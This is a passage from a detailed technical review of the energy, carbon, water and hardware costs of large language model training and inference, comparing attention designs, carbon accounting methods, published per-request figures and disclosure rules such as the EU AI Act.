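The hybrids saved more energy in decode (generating the answer) than in prefill (processing the prompt). In Fraunhofer IIS's *Rethinking the Energy Bill of Large Language Model Inference*, Ma puts the energy for a request with a 16,000-token prompt and a 1,000-token answer at 267 joules for the Mamba-2 hybrid and 495 for a standard transformer. Prefill accounts for about 165 joules of the hybrid's total, at 10.1 millijoules per prompt token, and about 228 of the transformer's, at 13.9. Nearly three-quarters of the saving therefore comes from decode, although the answer has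 only a sixteenth as many tokens as the prompt.

The real gap may be wider, because Ma and colleagues take the energy per answer token from runs that start with a one-token prompt and generate 16,000 tokens. The cache in such a run is on average about half as long as the one a transformer rereads after a 16,000-token prompt.

Their cleanest comparison is between two versions of a single model, one with a compressed KV cache and one without. Both had the same base weights, vocabulary and training data. On short generations, the compressed version, which uses multi-head latent attention, needed 12–25% more energy, mainly because extra matrix multiplications lengthened each decode step. The results for long generations are in an earlier section.

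The other models differ in training and vocabulary as well as layers. If one vocabulary splits the same document into 10% more tokens than another, a model that uses the same energy per token will use at least 10% more energy on the document. Energy per page of text would be a fairer measure for these models. The study also doesn't compare the quality of the models' answers.

### Training to the same quality

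The same question of quality applies to comparisons of training energy. *Attentions Under the Microscope* tested eight kinds of attention in up to five models, changing only the attention layers. Training GPT-2 took 1.39 megajoules with ordinary attention, 1.07 with FlashAttention and 1.43 with a sliding window. Training ModernBERT, which reads text in both directions, took 2.55 with ordinary attention and 1.54 with FlashAttention.

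These differences can't come from how fast each design's computation grows with text length, because the training texts had at most 512 tokens. At that length, attention accounts for about 5% of the FLOPs in the layers of the smallest GPT-2, yet FlashAttention cut total energy by 23%. The test therefore can't show whether sliding-window or linear attention would save energy on long texts.

The paper warns that training models for the same number of epochs, or passes through the data, does not mean they perform equally well. The training losses fell at different rates, so a design that used less energy over the same number of epochs might need more epochs to perform as well as the others. The GPT-2 totals also match about 20 epochs rather than the stated 30, so comparing totals between models is unreliable.

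In a much larger experiment, *Olmo Hybrid*, Merrill, Li and colleagues (2026) trained a hybrid with 7.0 billion parameters on up to 6 trillion tokens. They compared it with Olmo 3, a 6.8-billion-parameter transformer with nearly the same training recipe, and adjusted the hybrid's shape so that the two trained at about the same speed. The hybrid matched the transformer's loss on web text with 35% fewer tokens, and its MMLU score with 49% fewer.

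Merrill and colleagues didn't report energy use, but the amount of computation gives a rough estimate. Training Olmo 3 took about 2.6 × 10²³ FLOPs, which would use about 100 megawatt-hours on H100s running at 50% utilisation and 700 watts. Training on 35% fewer tokens would save roughly 36 megawatt-hours.

This saving came from the hybrid learning more from each token, not from a lower exponent. Olmo 3 already uses sliding windows in three-quarters of its layers, and the hybrid changes only those layers, replacing the sliding windows with Gated DeltaNet. Both models keep full attention in the remaining quarter, so their quadratic terms are about the same size.

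Merrill and colleagues report that the hybrid scored 14.1 points higher than Olmo 3 at 64,000 tokens on RULER, a test of finding and using information in long texts, but the two models used different methods to extend their context. With the same method, the hybrid led by 6 points, with 76.9 against 70.9. At 4,000 tokens, the hybrid did slightly worse, with 92.8 against 95.8.

The type of recurrent layer also matters. In smaller tests with identical data and optimiser settings, Merrill and colleagues measured prediction error in bits per byte on a set of benchmarks. At about one billion parameters, the error was 0.682 for the transformer, 0.669 for the Gated DeltaNet hybrid, 0.698 for a hybrid with Mamba-2 layers and 0.718 for pure Mamba-2. The models had the same number of layers and width but slightly different numbers of parameters. Their fitted curves suggest that at 70 billion parameters,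 a Gated DeltaNet hybrid would need 1.9 times fewer tokens than a transformer. That size is far beyond those they fitted, and the uncertainty range for the predicted difference already includes zero at 10²² FLOPs.

Pure recurrent models can also do well by this measure. In *xLSTM Scaling Laws*, Beck, Schweighofer and colleagues (2025) compared transformers with xLSTM, a design with a fixed-size memory, in 672 training runs. They counted all of attention's computation instead of using the 6ND approximation, which would have hidden the difference between the designs. For the same training FLOPs, xLSTM reached a lower loss across almost five orders of magnitude of computation. With 16,000-token prompts, it also produced its first token in 30–50% less time than a transformer of the same size.

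A model that takes less computation to train doesn't necessarily use less energy when it runs. Beck and colleagues found that the best xLSTM model for a given training budget has more parameters than the best transformer. A server has to read those extra parameters at each decoding step, which could cancel the saving on short requests.

Equal loss also doesn't guarantee equal recall. Merrill and colleagues tested Falcon Mamba, a pure state-space model with about as many parameters and training tokens as Olmo 3. On RULER, Falcon Mamba scored 68 at 4,000 tokens and 5 at 32,000, while Olmo 3 scored 95 and 78. The models were trained on different data, so the design may not explain the whole gap, but Falcon Mamba's low energy use on long inputs doesn't count as a saving when its recall is this poor.

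### Choosing a design for a particular workload

Once two models are good enough for the job, the choice depends on the mix of requests. The expected energy per request is

E = p₁·E(n₁) + p₂·E(n₂) + …

where pᵢ is the share of requests with length nᵢ and E(nᵢ) is the energy that one of them takes.

Suppose a company has to choose between models A and B, which give equally good answers of 500 tokens. Model A follows the equation that Krupp and colleagues fitted to their measurements on two H200s. Model B is an invented hybrid with a quarter as many attention layers. It uses a quarter as much energy for the two attention terms, which are the quadratic part of prefill and the extra cost of answering after a long prompt. It uses 20% more for everything else, perhaps because its software is less mature. In watt-hours, the two curves are

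A(n) = 0.360 + 7.77 × 10⁻⁶·n + 9.97 × 10⁻¹¹·n²

B(n) = 0.432 + 5.24 × 10⁻⁶·n + 2.49 × 10⁻¹¹·n²

They cross at about 18,400 tokens. A request with 1,000 input tokens takes 0.37 Wh with A and 0.44 with B. With 10,000 tokens it takes 0.45 and 0.49 Wh, and with 100,000 it takes 2.13 and 1.21. (The measurements behind A start at 10,000 tokens, so the figures for 1,000 are extrapolations.) Three possible workloads give these averages:

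| Workload | 1,000 tokens | 10,000 tokens | 100,000 tokens | Mean length | A (Wh per request) | B (Wh per request) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chat | 95% | 5% | 0% | 1,450 | 0.37 | 0.44 |
| Documents | 70% | 20% | 10% | 12,700 | 0.56 | 0.52 |
| Agent | 10% | 30% | 60% | 63,100 | 1.45 | 0.91 |

Model A uses 15% less energy for chat, and B uses 37% less for the agent. For documents, B uses 6% less, even though the mean length is well below the crossover. Putting the mean length of 12,700 tokens into the two equations would give 0.47 Wh for A and 0.50 Wh for B, so the company would wrongly choose A. The quadratic term depends on the average of n², which equals the square of the mean plus the variance. For the document workload, that average is about six times the square of the mean, because a few requests are very long. If all requests had either 1,000 or 100,000 tokens, B would use less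 energy once 7% of them had 100,000.

The curves also depend on how the server runs, and both assume it handles one request at a time. If batching cut the fixed and basic output terms to a tenth and left the other terms unchanged, the crossover would fall from 18,400 tokens to about 2,600. B's energy savings on the document workload would then be even larger.

Prefix caching could reverse the result for the agent. Suppose each 100,000-token request consists of 98,000 tokens that the server has already processed and 2,000 new ones. If caching worked for both designs, A would need about 0.84 Wh and B about 0.56. But if it worked only for A, B would still need 1.21 Wh, and the company would use less energy with A, the standard transformer.

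## From one run to the full environmental cost

Most of the figures so far cover the energy GPUs use during a single run. A full account must also include the rest of the server, spare machines, cooling, emissions from power plants, water, manufacturing the hardware and the experiments that preceded the run.

### From chip energy to emissions

The calculation starts with the energy used by the chips, then adds the energy used by the rest of the server and by machines kept idle to handle sudden demand. Multiplying the sum by the data centre's power usage effectiveness (PUE), which is the facility's total energy divided by the energy of its computing equipment, accounts for cooling and power conversion. The last step multiplies this total by the carbon intensity of the electricity, in grams of CO2 equivalent per kilowatt-hour.

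*Measuring the environmental impact of delivering AI at Google Scale* (Elsworth, Huang and colleagues, 2025) breaks down the energy used by the median text prompt to Google's Gemini app in May 2025. The active AI chips used 0.14 Wh, the servers' ordinary processors and memory 0.06 Wh, idle machines 0.02 Wh and the building 0.02 Wh. The total was 0.24 Wh, about 1.7 times the energy used by the active AI chips alone.

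Morrison, Smith and Strubell (2026), in *The Hidden Cost of Thinking*, multiply GPU energy by 1.74 to account for the rest of the server and by a PUE of 1.2, which together more than double it. PUE varies, from 1.09 across Google's data centres to a US average of 1.59 in 2020.

The equation in an earlier section gives 2.13 Wh for the request with 100,000 input tokens and 500 output tokens on two H200s. At an assumed PUE of 1.2, the facility uses 2.56 Wh, which causes about 1 gram of emissions at 400 g/kWh. A million such requests would use 2.6 MWh and emit 1 tonne. But the 2.13 Wh covers only the GPUs, and applying the 1.74 server factor would raise these totals to 4.4 MWh and 1.8 tonnes.

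PUE and carbon intensity don't depend on the length of the input. They scale the energy curve by the same factor at every length, so the curves of two designs that run in the same data centre still cross at the same length.

### Location-based and market-based carbon

Companies can calculate the carbon intensity of their electricity in two ways. A location-based figure uses the average emissions of the grid that supplies the data centre. A market-based figure uses the emissions of the generators from which the company buys its electricity, so clean-energy contracts can lower it. For 2024, Google's location-based figure was 345 g/kWh and its market-based figure was 94 g/kWh. The electricity for its median prompt causes 0.083 grams of emissions using the location-based figure, or 0.023 grams using the market-based figure, which is the one Google reports.

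Patterson, Gonzalez and colleagues (2021) explain in *Carbon Emissions and Large Neural Network Training* that the usual rules for crediting clean energy let a company match a megawatt-hour used in Georgia in July with a clean one bought in Montana in November, even though the power plants that supplied Georgia in July still ran. The paper's own method for Google counts only clean energy bought on the same local grid in the same hour. Even by this stricter method, Google's wind contracts cut the carbon intensity of its Iowa data centre from 478 to 80 g/kWh.

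Location-based figures are more useful for comparing model designs, because a company's energy contracts are unrelated to how its models work. The choice between location-based and market-based figures also affects trends. Elsworth and colleagues report that energy per median prompt fell 33-fold in a year, and that the market-based emissions from this energy fell 47-fold. Location-based emissions would have fallen about 35-fold.

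### Water and hardware

Many data centres evaporate water for cooling, and so do most power plants that run on steam. If E is the energy of the computing equipment, the water consumed is

water = E × (on-site litres per kWh) + E × PUE × (power-plant litres per kWh).

Google's data centres consume an average of 1.15 litres of water per kWh on site. In *Holistically Evaluating the Environmental Impact of Creating Language Models*, Morrison, Na and colleagues (2025) assumed no on-site consumption because their cooling system reuses its water in a closed loop. Their figures for water consumed at power plants were 1.29 litres per kWh in Texas and 3.10 in Iowa. At Google's on-site rate, the example request would consume about 5.7 millilitres of water with Texas electricity (2.4 on site and 3.3 at the power plant) and 10.4 with Iowa electricity.

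Google's published figure of 0.26 millilitres of water per prompt covers only water used on site. At the Texas rate, power plants would add 0.31 millilitres, more than doubling the figure.

Researchers usually estimate a run's share of hardware manufacturing emissions by dividing those emissions by the hours in the hardware's expected life and multiplying by the chip-hours used. Morrison and colleagues assumed 3,700 kg of CO2 equivalent for a server with eight GPUs, or 463 kg per GPU. Over four years, that comes to 13 grams per GPU-hour. This assumes the chips work around the clock; if they worked half the time, 26 grams should be assigned to each working hour.

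An H100 running at 700 watts causes about 485 grams of electricity emissions per hour, given the 2026 study's multipliers and Texas electricity at 332 g/kWh. Manufacturing adds 13 grams per hour, or less than 3%. That share grows when electricity is cleaner, as in Google's market-based total, where hardware and other non-electricity emissions make up 0.010 of the 0.033 grams per prompt. It also grows in memory-bound work, because a chip drawing 250 watts during decode has the same hourly manufacturing emissions as one drawing 700. All of these figures are rough, since Nvidia doesn't publish the manufacturing emissions of its GPUs.

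### Mistral's life-cycle assessment

A life-cycle assessment adds up the impacts of a product from raw materials to disposal and covers more than carbon. The French company Mistral published results from one for its Mistral Large 2 model in July 2025. The consultancy Carbone 4 carried it out with support from ADEME, France's environmental agency, and two other consultancies reviewed it. Mistral AI's *Our contribution to a global environmental standard for AI* (2025) gives these results:

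| | Greenhouse gases (CO2 equivalent) | Water | Depletion of minerals (antimony equivalent) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral Large 2, up to January 2025 | 20,400 tonnes | 281,000 cubic metres | 660 kg |
| One 400-token reply | 1.14 grams | 45 millilitres | 0.16 milligrams |

The unit in the last column weights each material by its scarcity. Mistral equates 660 kg in this unit to extracting about 280 kg of gold. The assessment uses location-based carbon accounting and includes server manufacturing.

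Mistral describes the 20,400 tonnes both as the footprint of training and as the impacts "after 18 months of usage", so it is unclear whether the figure includes usage. The Decoder's *Mistral AI publishes the first comprehensive life cycle assessment* includes 18 months of operation in the total, while *French AI startup discloses full lifecycle consumption and emissions* attributes it to training alone.

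Each reply accounts for 0.16 milligrams of antimony equivalent, so 4.1 billion replies would account for the entire 660 kg. Those replies would have emitted 4,700 tonnes, or 23% of the carbon total. If the per-reply figures are typical of the whole period, training and other fixed sources caused at least three-quarters of the emissions, whichever reading is correct.

The larger gap is that Mistral gave no figure for energy use. Sasha Luccioni, a researcher at the AI company Hugging Face, pointed out this omission and the lack of detail about methods in *Mistral's new "environmental audit" shows how much AI is hurting the planet*. Without the energy total, outsiders can't recalculate the emissions for another grid or check them against a FLOP count. Mistral also acknowledges that it had to approximate the impacts of manufacturing GPUs, which are a significant part of the total impact.

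Comparing Mistral's 1.14 grams with Google's 0.03 would be misleading. Google's figure is market-based and describes a median prompt of unknown length. With location-based electricity, it would be about 0.09 grams. This accounting change alone cuts the gap from about 35-fold to 12-fold.

Full assessments remain uncommon. Léobet, Lavallée and Lorré (2026), in *Life Cycle Assessment of Pre-training the Lucie 7B Open-Source Large Language Model*, carried one out for a smaller model trained on Jean Zay, a French public supercomputer. They note that most published estimates still include little about manufacturing or water.

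### Failed runs, tuning and design search

Developers who report training energy usually count only the final run and leave out crashed runs, tests of settings and data, and abandoned designs. In *Energy and Policy Considerations for Deep Learning in NLP*, Strubell, Ganesh and McCallum (2019) examined the logs from developing one of their own models, a small one for language analysis. Training it once took 120 GPU-hours. Developing it took 4,789 jobs over six months and about 240,000 GPU-hours, 2,000 times as much.

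Large models have a lower ratio, because nobody can afford to repeat the biggest run many times. Morrison and colleagues measured development for the OLMo models of the Allen Institute for AI, which have up to 13 billion active parameters:

| | Energy (MWh) | Emissions (tonnes) | Water (cubic metres) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 813 development runs | 459 | 159 | 843 |
| Final training runs | 913 | 312 | 1,921 |
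| Hardware manufacture | – | 22 | 5 |

Development emitted half as much as the final runs, or about a third of total emissions. The 2026 study cites this result as about 50% of total compute, which is too high, since development took 41% of the GPU-hours in the original figures.

For the next generation, Olmo 3, development took 82% of the 8.3 million GPU-hours used. Morrison and colleagues put total emissions at 4,251 tonnes. Development caused 2,757 tonnes, generating synthetic training data 675, the final runs 647 and hardware 172. An estimate covering only the final runs would have included 15% of the total.

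Development grew because the training process has more stages than before, and each needs its own experiments. Development took 68.5% of GPU-hours for the initial training on text and more than 91% for every later stage. Much of the later work also involves long outputs. During reinforcement learning, the 32-billion-parameter reasoning model wrote answers that averaged more than 10,000 tokens. Training specific to this model used 17 times as much energy as the equivalent training of the version that answers directly, and 87% of that energy went to writing the answers.

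Developing a new attention design therefore uses energy that a comparison of finished models leaves out. Whether this energy matters depends on how many later models use the design. The field's best-known dispute over an energy estimate centres on this question.

### How one estimate came out 88 times too high

In 2019, Google researchers led by David So published the Evolved Transformer, a variant of the transformer that they found by neural architecture search. In such a search, a program generates thousands of candidate designs, trains each one briefly and keeps the best. The paper reported that the search took 979 million training steps, but it didn't report how much energy the search used.

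Strubell and colleagues estimated the emissions as outsiders. According to an earlier paper, Transformer Big, the large version of the original transformer, took 84 hours to train for 300,000 steps on eight Nvidia P100 GPUs. At that speed, 979 million steps would take 274,120 hours. The eight GPUs and their server drew an estimated 1,515 watts, and the average PUE was 1.58, which gives 656,000 kWh. At the US average of 0.954 pounds of CO2 per kWh, that comes to 626,155 pounds, or 284 tonnes. Their paper's opening table listed this alongside the lifetime emissions of a car, 126,000 pounds including fuel, and the comparison with five cars became famous.

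Patterson and colleagues, whose team included the researchers who had run the search, recalculated it from Google's records:

| Correction | Divides the estimate by | Remaining emissions (tonnes) |
|---|---|---|
| Estimate of 2019 | – | 284 |
| The search trained the smaller Transformer Base, not Transformer Big | 2.3 | 122 |
| It used batches of 4,096 tokens, not 32,768, so one chip could do the work of each step | 8 | 15.2 |
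| It ran on Google's TPU v2 chips, not P100s | 3.3 | 4.6 |
| The data centre had a PUE of 1.10, not 1.58 | 1.4 | 3.2 |

The carbon intensity of the grid in Georgia, where the search ran, was close to the US average and hardly changed the result. As a check, 200 chips running for 6.8 days at 208 watts each, with a PUE of 1.10, use about 7,500 kWh, which also gives 3.2 tonnes.

Only the first two corrections concern mistakes about what Google had run, and they account for a factor of 18.7. Google's researchers had saved computation by searching with a small stand-in task, but described this in scattered parts of their paper. The remaining factor of nearly five arises because Strubell and colleagues had asked a different question. They wanted to know what the search would emit on ordinary GPUs in an average US data centre, and the corrected answer to that is 15.2 tonnes. They had also listed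 a much lower computing time, 32,623 hours on a single TPU, but couldn't convert it to emissions because Google hadn't published the chip's power consumption.

Journalists added another error by presenting the search's emissions as those of training one model. A search happens once, and anyone can then use the design. Patterson and colleagues estimate that the Evolved Transformer saved 48.5 tonnes when Google trained its Meena chatbot, 15 times what the search had emitted. That estimate may be too high, because the new design needed 25% less energy than the original transformer on translation. The same percentage saving on Meena would be about 32 tonnes, which is still ten times the search's emissions.

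Later papers still use the original figure despite its correction. *Counting Carbon* (2023) repeats the comparison with five cars, and *ML-EcoLyzer* (Miñoza, Laylo and colleagues, 2026) attributes the 284 tonnes to tuning BERT-large, a model that was not part of the search.

A short disclosure can prevent such errors. *Primer* (2021), which describes a later search by Google researchers, gives the chip-days used, the PUE and the carbon intensity, so any reader can recalculate its total of 2.06 tonnes. Strubell commented on the draft of the 2021 correction and later co-wrote both of the Olmo studies, which measure power during training instead of inferring it from other people's papers.

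### Energy per request in production

Outsiders estimating the energy of a chatbot request face the same difficulty, but since 2025 Google and OpenAI have given figures of their own, and researchers at Microsoft have published a detailed estimate in *Energy Use of AI Inference, Efficiency Pathways, and Test-Time Scaling*:

| Source | Request | Energy (Wh) | What it includes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Google, full boundary | Median Gemini text prompt | 0.24 | Chips, rest of server, idle machines, PUE |
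| Google, narrow boundary | The same, in the most efficient tenth of data centres | 0.10 | Active AI chips only |
| OpenAI | "Average" ChatGPT query | 0.34 | Not stated |
| Microsoft researchers | 500 tokens in, about 300 out | 0.31 | Whole server, PUE |
| Microsoft researchers | 500 tokens in, about 5,000 out | 3.91 | Whole server, PUE |

None of these figures includes training, as far as the sources state. Google also leaves out external networks and users' devices.

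The Microsoft team multiplied the power of a server with eight H100s by the time it needs to generate an answer, using published speeds for fully loaded servers. They simulated 10,000 requests to models with more than 200 billion parameters. The middle half of the results fell between 0.16 and 0.60 Wh for ordinary requests and between 2.15 and 7.05 Wh for long ones. An earlier version, *Energy Use of AI Inference* by Oviedo, Kazhamiaka and colleagues, had medians of 0.34 Wh for ordinary requests and 4.32 Wh for long ones.

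"Long" here refers to the answer. The estimate keeps the input at 500 tokens and assumes that generation speed stays constant beyond 4,000 output tokens, although in practice a growing cache slows it down. Estimated energy therefore rises about 13-fold for answers about 15 times as long, and the team acknowledges that its figure for very long answers is probably too low. In Chung and colleagues' measurements on Qwen 3 32B, energy rose faster than answer length, with answers 11 times as long using 23 times the energy.

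Google's median is also a poor guide to the energy used by long requests. Elsworth and colleagues calculate the average energy per prompt for each model, rank the models, and report the average of whichever model serves the middle prompt, rather than taking the median of individual prompts. If 5% of users send whole books to a larger model, the published figure won't change. The figure can also drop suddenly when a company moves most of its users to a smaller model, which may explain part of the 33-fold fall in a year.

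Multiplying the median energy per request by the number of requests underestimates the total, because a few long requests use a large share of the energy. At the median of 0.31 Wh, a billion requests a day would use 0.31 GWh. The Microsoft team's total is 0.7 GWh a day, partly because the mean is higher than the median and they add 31% for uneven demand, spare servers and networking. If a tenth of the requests have long answers, the total rises to 1.7 GWh a day.

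### When inference overtakes training

Training happens once and inference with every request, so inference uses more energy in total after

N = (energy of training) ÷ (energy per request)

requests. For the 7-billion-parameter OLMo 2, with prompts and answers of about 200 tokens each, Morrison and colleagues put N at 21 billion if the server handles requests in large batches. If requests arrive once a second, N falls to 1 billion, because each one uses 20 times as much energy.

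Prompt length has an even larger effect. Training Llama 3 8B took about 7 × 10²³ FLOPs. Processing a 1,000-token prompt takes 1.4 × 10¹³ FLOPs, so prompts of that length would match the training compute after about 50 billion requests. A 100,000-token prompt takes 4.0 × 10¹⁵ FLOPs, which reduces the number to about 180 million. At a million requests a day, the short prompts would take more than 130 years to match training and the long ones about six months. Training and prompt processing (prefill) are both compute-bound, so energy should follow roughly the same pattern. Including answer generation would shorten both times, and including development would lengthen them. With Olmo 3's ratio of development to final runs, the long prompts would need about two and a half years to match development and training combined.

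*Toward Sustainable Generative AI* (Kim, Yoo and Chung, 2025) also describes a way to compare products by dividing the training emissions by the expected number of requests and adding the result to the emissions of each request. The total depends on a forecast of how much the model will be used. A model that takes more energy to train but less to answer each request may not save energy overall if its developer replaces it after three months.

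### Whether cheaper long contexts increase total energy

When a technology becomes more efficient, it usually becomes cheaper, and people use more of it. This rebound effect cancels part of the saving. If use grows so much that total consumption rises, economists call the result the Jevons paradox, after William Stanley Jevons, who described it for coal in 1865.

A rebound is harder to predict when energy use grows faster than input length. If engineers make a model ten times as efficient and its energy use grows linearly, users would have to send inputs ten times as long to cancel the saving. If the quadratic term dominates, inputs 3.2 times as long are enough, and for a cubic design, 2.2 times. However, people may send far longer inputs to a cheaper linear design than they would ever have sent to a quadratic one. For the 100,000-token request above, halving every term in the energy equation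 would save nothing if the user lengthened the prompt to 163,000 tokens.

Recent totals fit the rebound argument. In the IEA figures in the first section, energy per AI task falls at least tenfold a year, yet consumption by AI-focused data centres rose by 50% in 2025. *The Carbon Footprint of Machine Learning Training Will Plateau, Then Shrink* (2022) based its forecast on practices that had cut the emissions of training a transformer 65-fold in two years. But at the Allen Institute, emissions from creating a family of models rose from 493 tonnes for OLMo to 4,251 for Olmo 3. Correcting for server energy omitted from the OLMo figure reduces the growth to about five-fold. Morrison and colleagues suggest that small, cheap models may be an example of the Jevons paradox, because developers now put them into products that had no language model before.

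The best evidence on the other side is that efficiency gains nearly offset the growth in computing during the 2010s. Patterson and colleagues cite a finding that data centres' computing capacity grew by 550% from 2010 while their energy use grew by only 6%. The Microsoft team expects something similar for AI, estimating that better models, software and chips could bring the 1.7 GWh a day in the example above back down to 0.8 GWh. However, they hold the number and length of requests fixed, so their estimate leaves out any additional use that greater efficiency would bring about.

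The pattern of the 2010s has also ended, at least in the United States. According to figures that Kim and colleagues cite, data centres' share of the country's electricity rose from 1.9% in 2018 to 4.4% in 2023.

Rising totals alone don't prove a rebound. Models have become much more capable, and people might have sent longer documents and run more agents even at the same price per token. If so, efficiency gains have kept consumption below what it would otherwise have been. Some rebound seems likely, since few people would send 100,000-token prompts all day at the prices of a few years ago, but these figures don't show whether it exceeds the savings. Providers could test this directly by using their existing logs to compare the lengths of users' requests before and after a price cut on an unchanged model.

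## What is reported, what rules ask, and what a good report contains

Very few AI papers report energy use. In *Beyond State-of-the-Art*, McGinness, Pagendam and Offner (2026) used a language model to read all 5,285 papers in the main track of NeurIPS 2025, one of the largest AI conferences. About 40% of the papers gave some measure of the computing resources used, but only about 1% mentioned sustainability or environmental impact. To choose the model, the team tested eight on 200 of the papers, and the five strongest agreed on more than 90% of the answers. Models can agree and still be wrong, but the errors would have to be large for mentions of environmental impact to be common.

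### Disclosure in papers and model releases

In *Green AI* (2020), Roy Schwartz and colleagues argued that efficiency should be a measure of success alongside accuracy. They described the computation needed to produce a result as proportional to E × D × H, where E is the computation for one example, D is the number of training examples and H is the number of experiments used to tune settings. They recommended reporting FLOPs, which don't depend on the hardware or the local power grid. A superlinear design has a different E for every input length.

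In *Towards the Systematic Reporting of the Energy and Carbon Footprints of Machine Learning* (2020), Peter Henderson and colleagues asked for measured energy and carbon as well, and released a program to record them. They found that of 100 randomly chosen NeurIPS 2019 papers, 45 gave a running time, one measured energy and none reported carbon. McGinness and colleagues asked different questions, so the percentages aren't strictly comparable, but there is little sign of progress in six years.

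Researchers in language processing now report their hardware more often. Chen, Bao and colleagues (2026), in *More Computational Resources Do Not Ensure Higher Scholarly Impact*, searched 13,921 papers from three leading conferences using a language model, and checked the model against 400 papers annotated by hand. The share of papers naming a GPU model rose from about 30% in 2020 to 57% in 2025, and the share that also gave the number of GPUs rose from about 15% to 49%.

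But the hardware alone doesn't show how much energy was used, because an eight-GPU server may run for an hour or a month. Of the 240 papers the team examined that reported GPUs, only 38% gave a running time, a number of runs, a token count or any other clue to energy use. About half of all the papers named a GPU, so perhaps a fifth of the total gave such a clue. The real share may be higher, because the team looked only at the passages that mentioned GPUs.

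Reporting is worse in some other fields. For *Green Recommender Systems* (2025), Wegmeth, Vente and colleagues read all 79 full papers from the 2013 and 2023 editions of the main conference on recommender systems, the programs that suggest films or products. The share of papers that described their hardware was 19% in 2013 and 32% in 2023.

Developers of well-known models disclosed more about energy and emissions for a few years, then less. *Misinformation by Omission* (Luccioni, Gamazaychikov and colleagues, 2025) examined 754 notable models released between 2010 and early 2025. No developer published energy or emissions figures before 2019. The share of models with such figures peaked at 10% in 2022 and fell as more models became commercial products. On OpenRouter, a service that gives access to many companies' models, 84% of the tokens in May 2025 went through models whose developers had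 disclosed nothing that outsiders could use to estimate environmental impact.

Open models are not much better documented. Hugging Face, the main site for sharing them, has a field for training emissions, but *Hugging Carbon* (Wang, Ming and colleagues, 2026) found that fewer than 0.2% of the site's two million repositories disclose any environmental footprint. Many of the disclosed figures contain errors.

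The team estimated the missing figures for 5,227 popular models, mostly with the 6ND rule or similar linear formulas, and calculated total emissions of 60,000 tonnes of CO2 equivalent, plus or minus 24,000. They also tested coefficients other than 6 and cited a usual range of 5 to 8. For a model shaped like Llama-3.1 8B, attention raises the coefficient above 8 when training sequences exceed about 17,700 tokens, so the method would underestimate emissions from models trained mainly on long inputs.

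*The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2025) found that ten large developers, including OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and DeepSeek, disclosed none of the key environmental information it covers. Only IBM and Writer disclosed the energy and water used in the final training run. Mistral and Google both published environmental figures that year but are still among the ten, probably because those figures didn't cover the items or models that the index scored.

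Company-wide reports don't show the environmental cost of individual models. *AI giants are quiet on climate in sign of post-ESG Wall Street* (Maxwell, 2026) reported that, in August 2026, OpenAI and Anthropic were preparing to sell shares to the public without having disclosed their greenhouse gas emissions. The largest cloud companies do publish reports, but these describe their data centres. *AI boom puts Big Tech's transparency to the test* (Axios, 2026) reported that Microsoft had begun to give power and water figures for individual sites, while Amazon didn't state how much electricity it uses.

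Even companies that publish per-request figures, such as Google, OpenAI and Mistral, leave out the input length, so nobody can use these figures to estimate what a 100,000-token request would consume.

### What conferences require

Conference rules have focused on computation. In the 2025 NeurIPS checklist, authors state whether their paper gives the type of processor, the memory and the running time needed to reproduce each experiment. They may answer "no" if they give a reason. Under the checklist's guidelines, authors should also estimate the total computation and disclose whether the project needed more than the published experiments, for example because some runs failed.

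The ACL conferences on language processing use a checklist to ask authors for the number of parameters, the hardware, and the total computing budget, for example in GPU-hours. ICML, another large conference, requires a statement on a paper's wider impact, but discussing energy in it is optional.

GPU-hours allow a rough estimate of energy use, but they don't show how it grows with input length. If an experiment took 500 GPU-hours, repeating it with inputs twice as long could take between about 1,000 and 2,000, depending on how much of the computation grows quadratically.

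McGinness and colleagues propose that every paper should state the total CO2 its experiments emitted, as theirs does (2.49 kilograms). This would make researchers count failed runs, but the total depends on the local grid and how many experiments the team ran, so it wouldn't describe the design. For language models, they recommend estimating computation as two FLOPs per parameter for every input and output token. That rule leaves out attention, so it misses most of the computation on very long prompts.

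### What the EU's AI Act requires

Since August 2025, the European Union's AI Act has required providers of general-purpose models, which can perform many different tasks, to document the computation used in training and the "known or estimated energy consumption of the model". A provider that doesn't know a model's energy consumption may estimate it from the computation used. Providers of models released before August 2, 2025 have until August 2, 2027 to comply, according to the Green Software Foundation, which develops standards for measuring software emissions.

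Providers must show this documentation to the EU's AI Office and national authorities on request, but the public doesn't see it. They must also give separate information to companies that build on their models, but it need not cover energy use. Providers of open-source models are exempt from both duties unless the model is powerful enough to pose what the law calls systemic risk.

The AI Act doesn't define how to measure energy. Article 53(5) (reproduced in myctrl.tools' *Article 53.5*) allows the European Commission to set methods that make the documentation "comparable and verifiable". In November 2024, Commission officials said they would do so once a method existed (Euronews, 2024). The Commission was still studying the question in 2026. Its study covers training and inference and could lead to an energy and emissions label for AI, according to Digital Watch's *EU consultation closes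 on AI energy measurement*. But MLex's *AI model providers might face EU energy-efficiency labeling system* reported that the AI Act gives the Commission no legal basis for such a label.

Providers can follow a voluntary code of practice in the meantime. On its documentation form, they report training energy in megawatt-hours, but they may leave the field blank if they lack critical information from their cloud or hardware supplier. Sergey Lagodinsky, a member of the European Parliament, criticized an exemption in the code's energy provisions, as MLex reported in *EU lawmaker slams AI Act's code of practice over energy consumption 'loophole'*.

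For inference, providers use the form to report computation instead of energy, on a task they choose. The form's example is generating 100,000 tokens. Llama-3.1 8B would need about 4.0 × 10¹⁵ FLOPs to write those tokens as a single answer, but 1.4 × 10¹⁵ to write them as 1,000 answers of 100 tokens each. A provider could report either number, and the authorities couldn't compare it with another company's unless both companies stated the lengths of their answers.

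The emphasis on training leaves a larger gap. *Good for the Planet, Bad for Me?* (2026) cites an estimate that inference accounts for 60% of AI's energy use. *AI, Climate, and Regulation* (2024) concluded that the act did not address inference energy, proposed an interpretation that would include it, and recommended measuring the energy of whole servers.

An amending law that took effect on July 27, 2026, mainly delayed the rules for high-risk systems. *Digital Omnibus on AI*, an independent guide to the changes, reports that the law rolled back nothing already in force, so the duty to document energy should still apply. The amendment also removed the Commission's power to approve codes of practice through binding legislation. In the final text, the Council of the EU (2026) explains that such codes have limited legal effect and that a company following one isn't presumed to comply with the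 law.

### Scores and labels that hide input length

Technical standards usually reduce a system's impact to one number. The Software Carbon Intensity score, or SCI, is

SCI = (E × I + M) ÷ R

where E is the energy used, I is the carbon intensity of the electricity, M is the share of hardware emissions and R is the number of units of service. Pathania, Bamby and colleagues (2025), in *Calculating Software's Energy Use and Carbon Emissions*, give users and devices as examples of units. The Green Software Foundation, which created the SCI, has since developed a version for AI.

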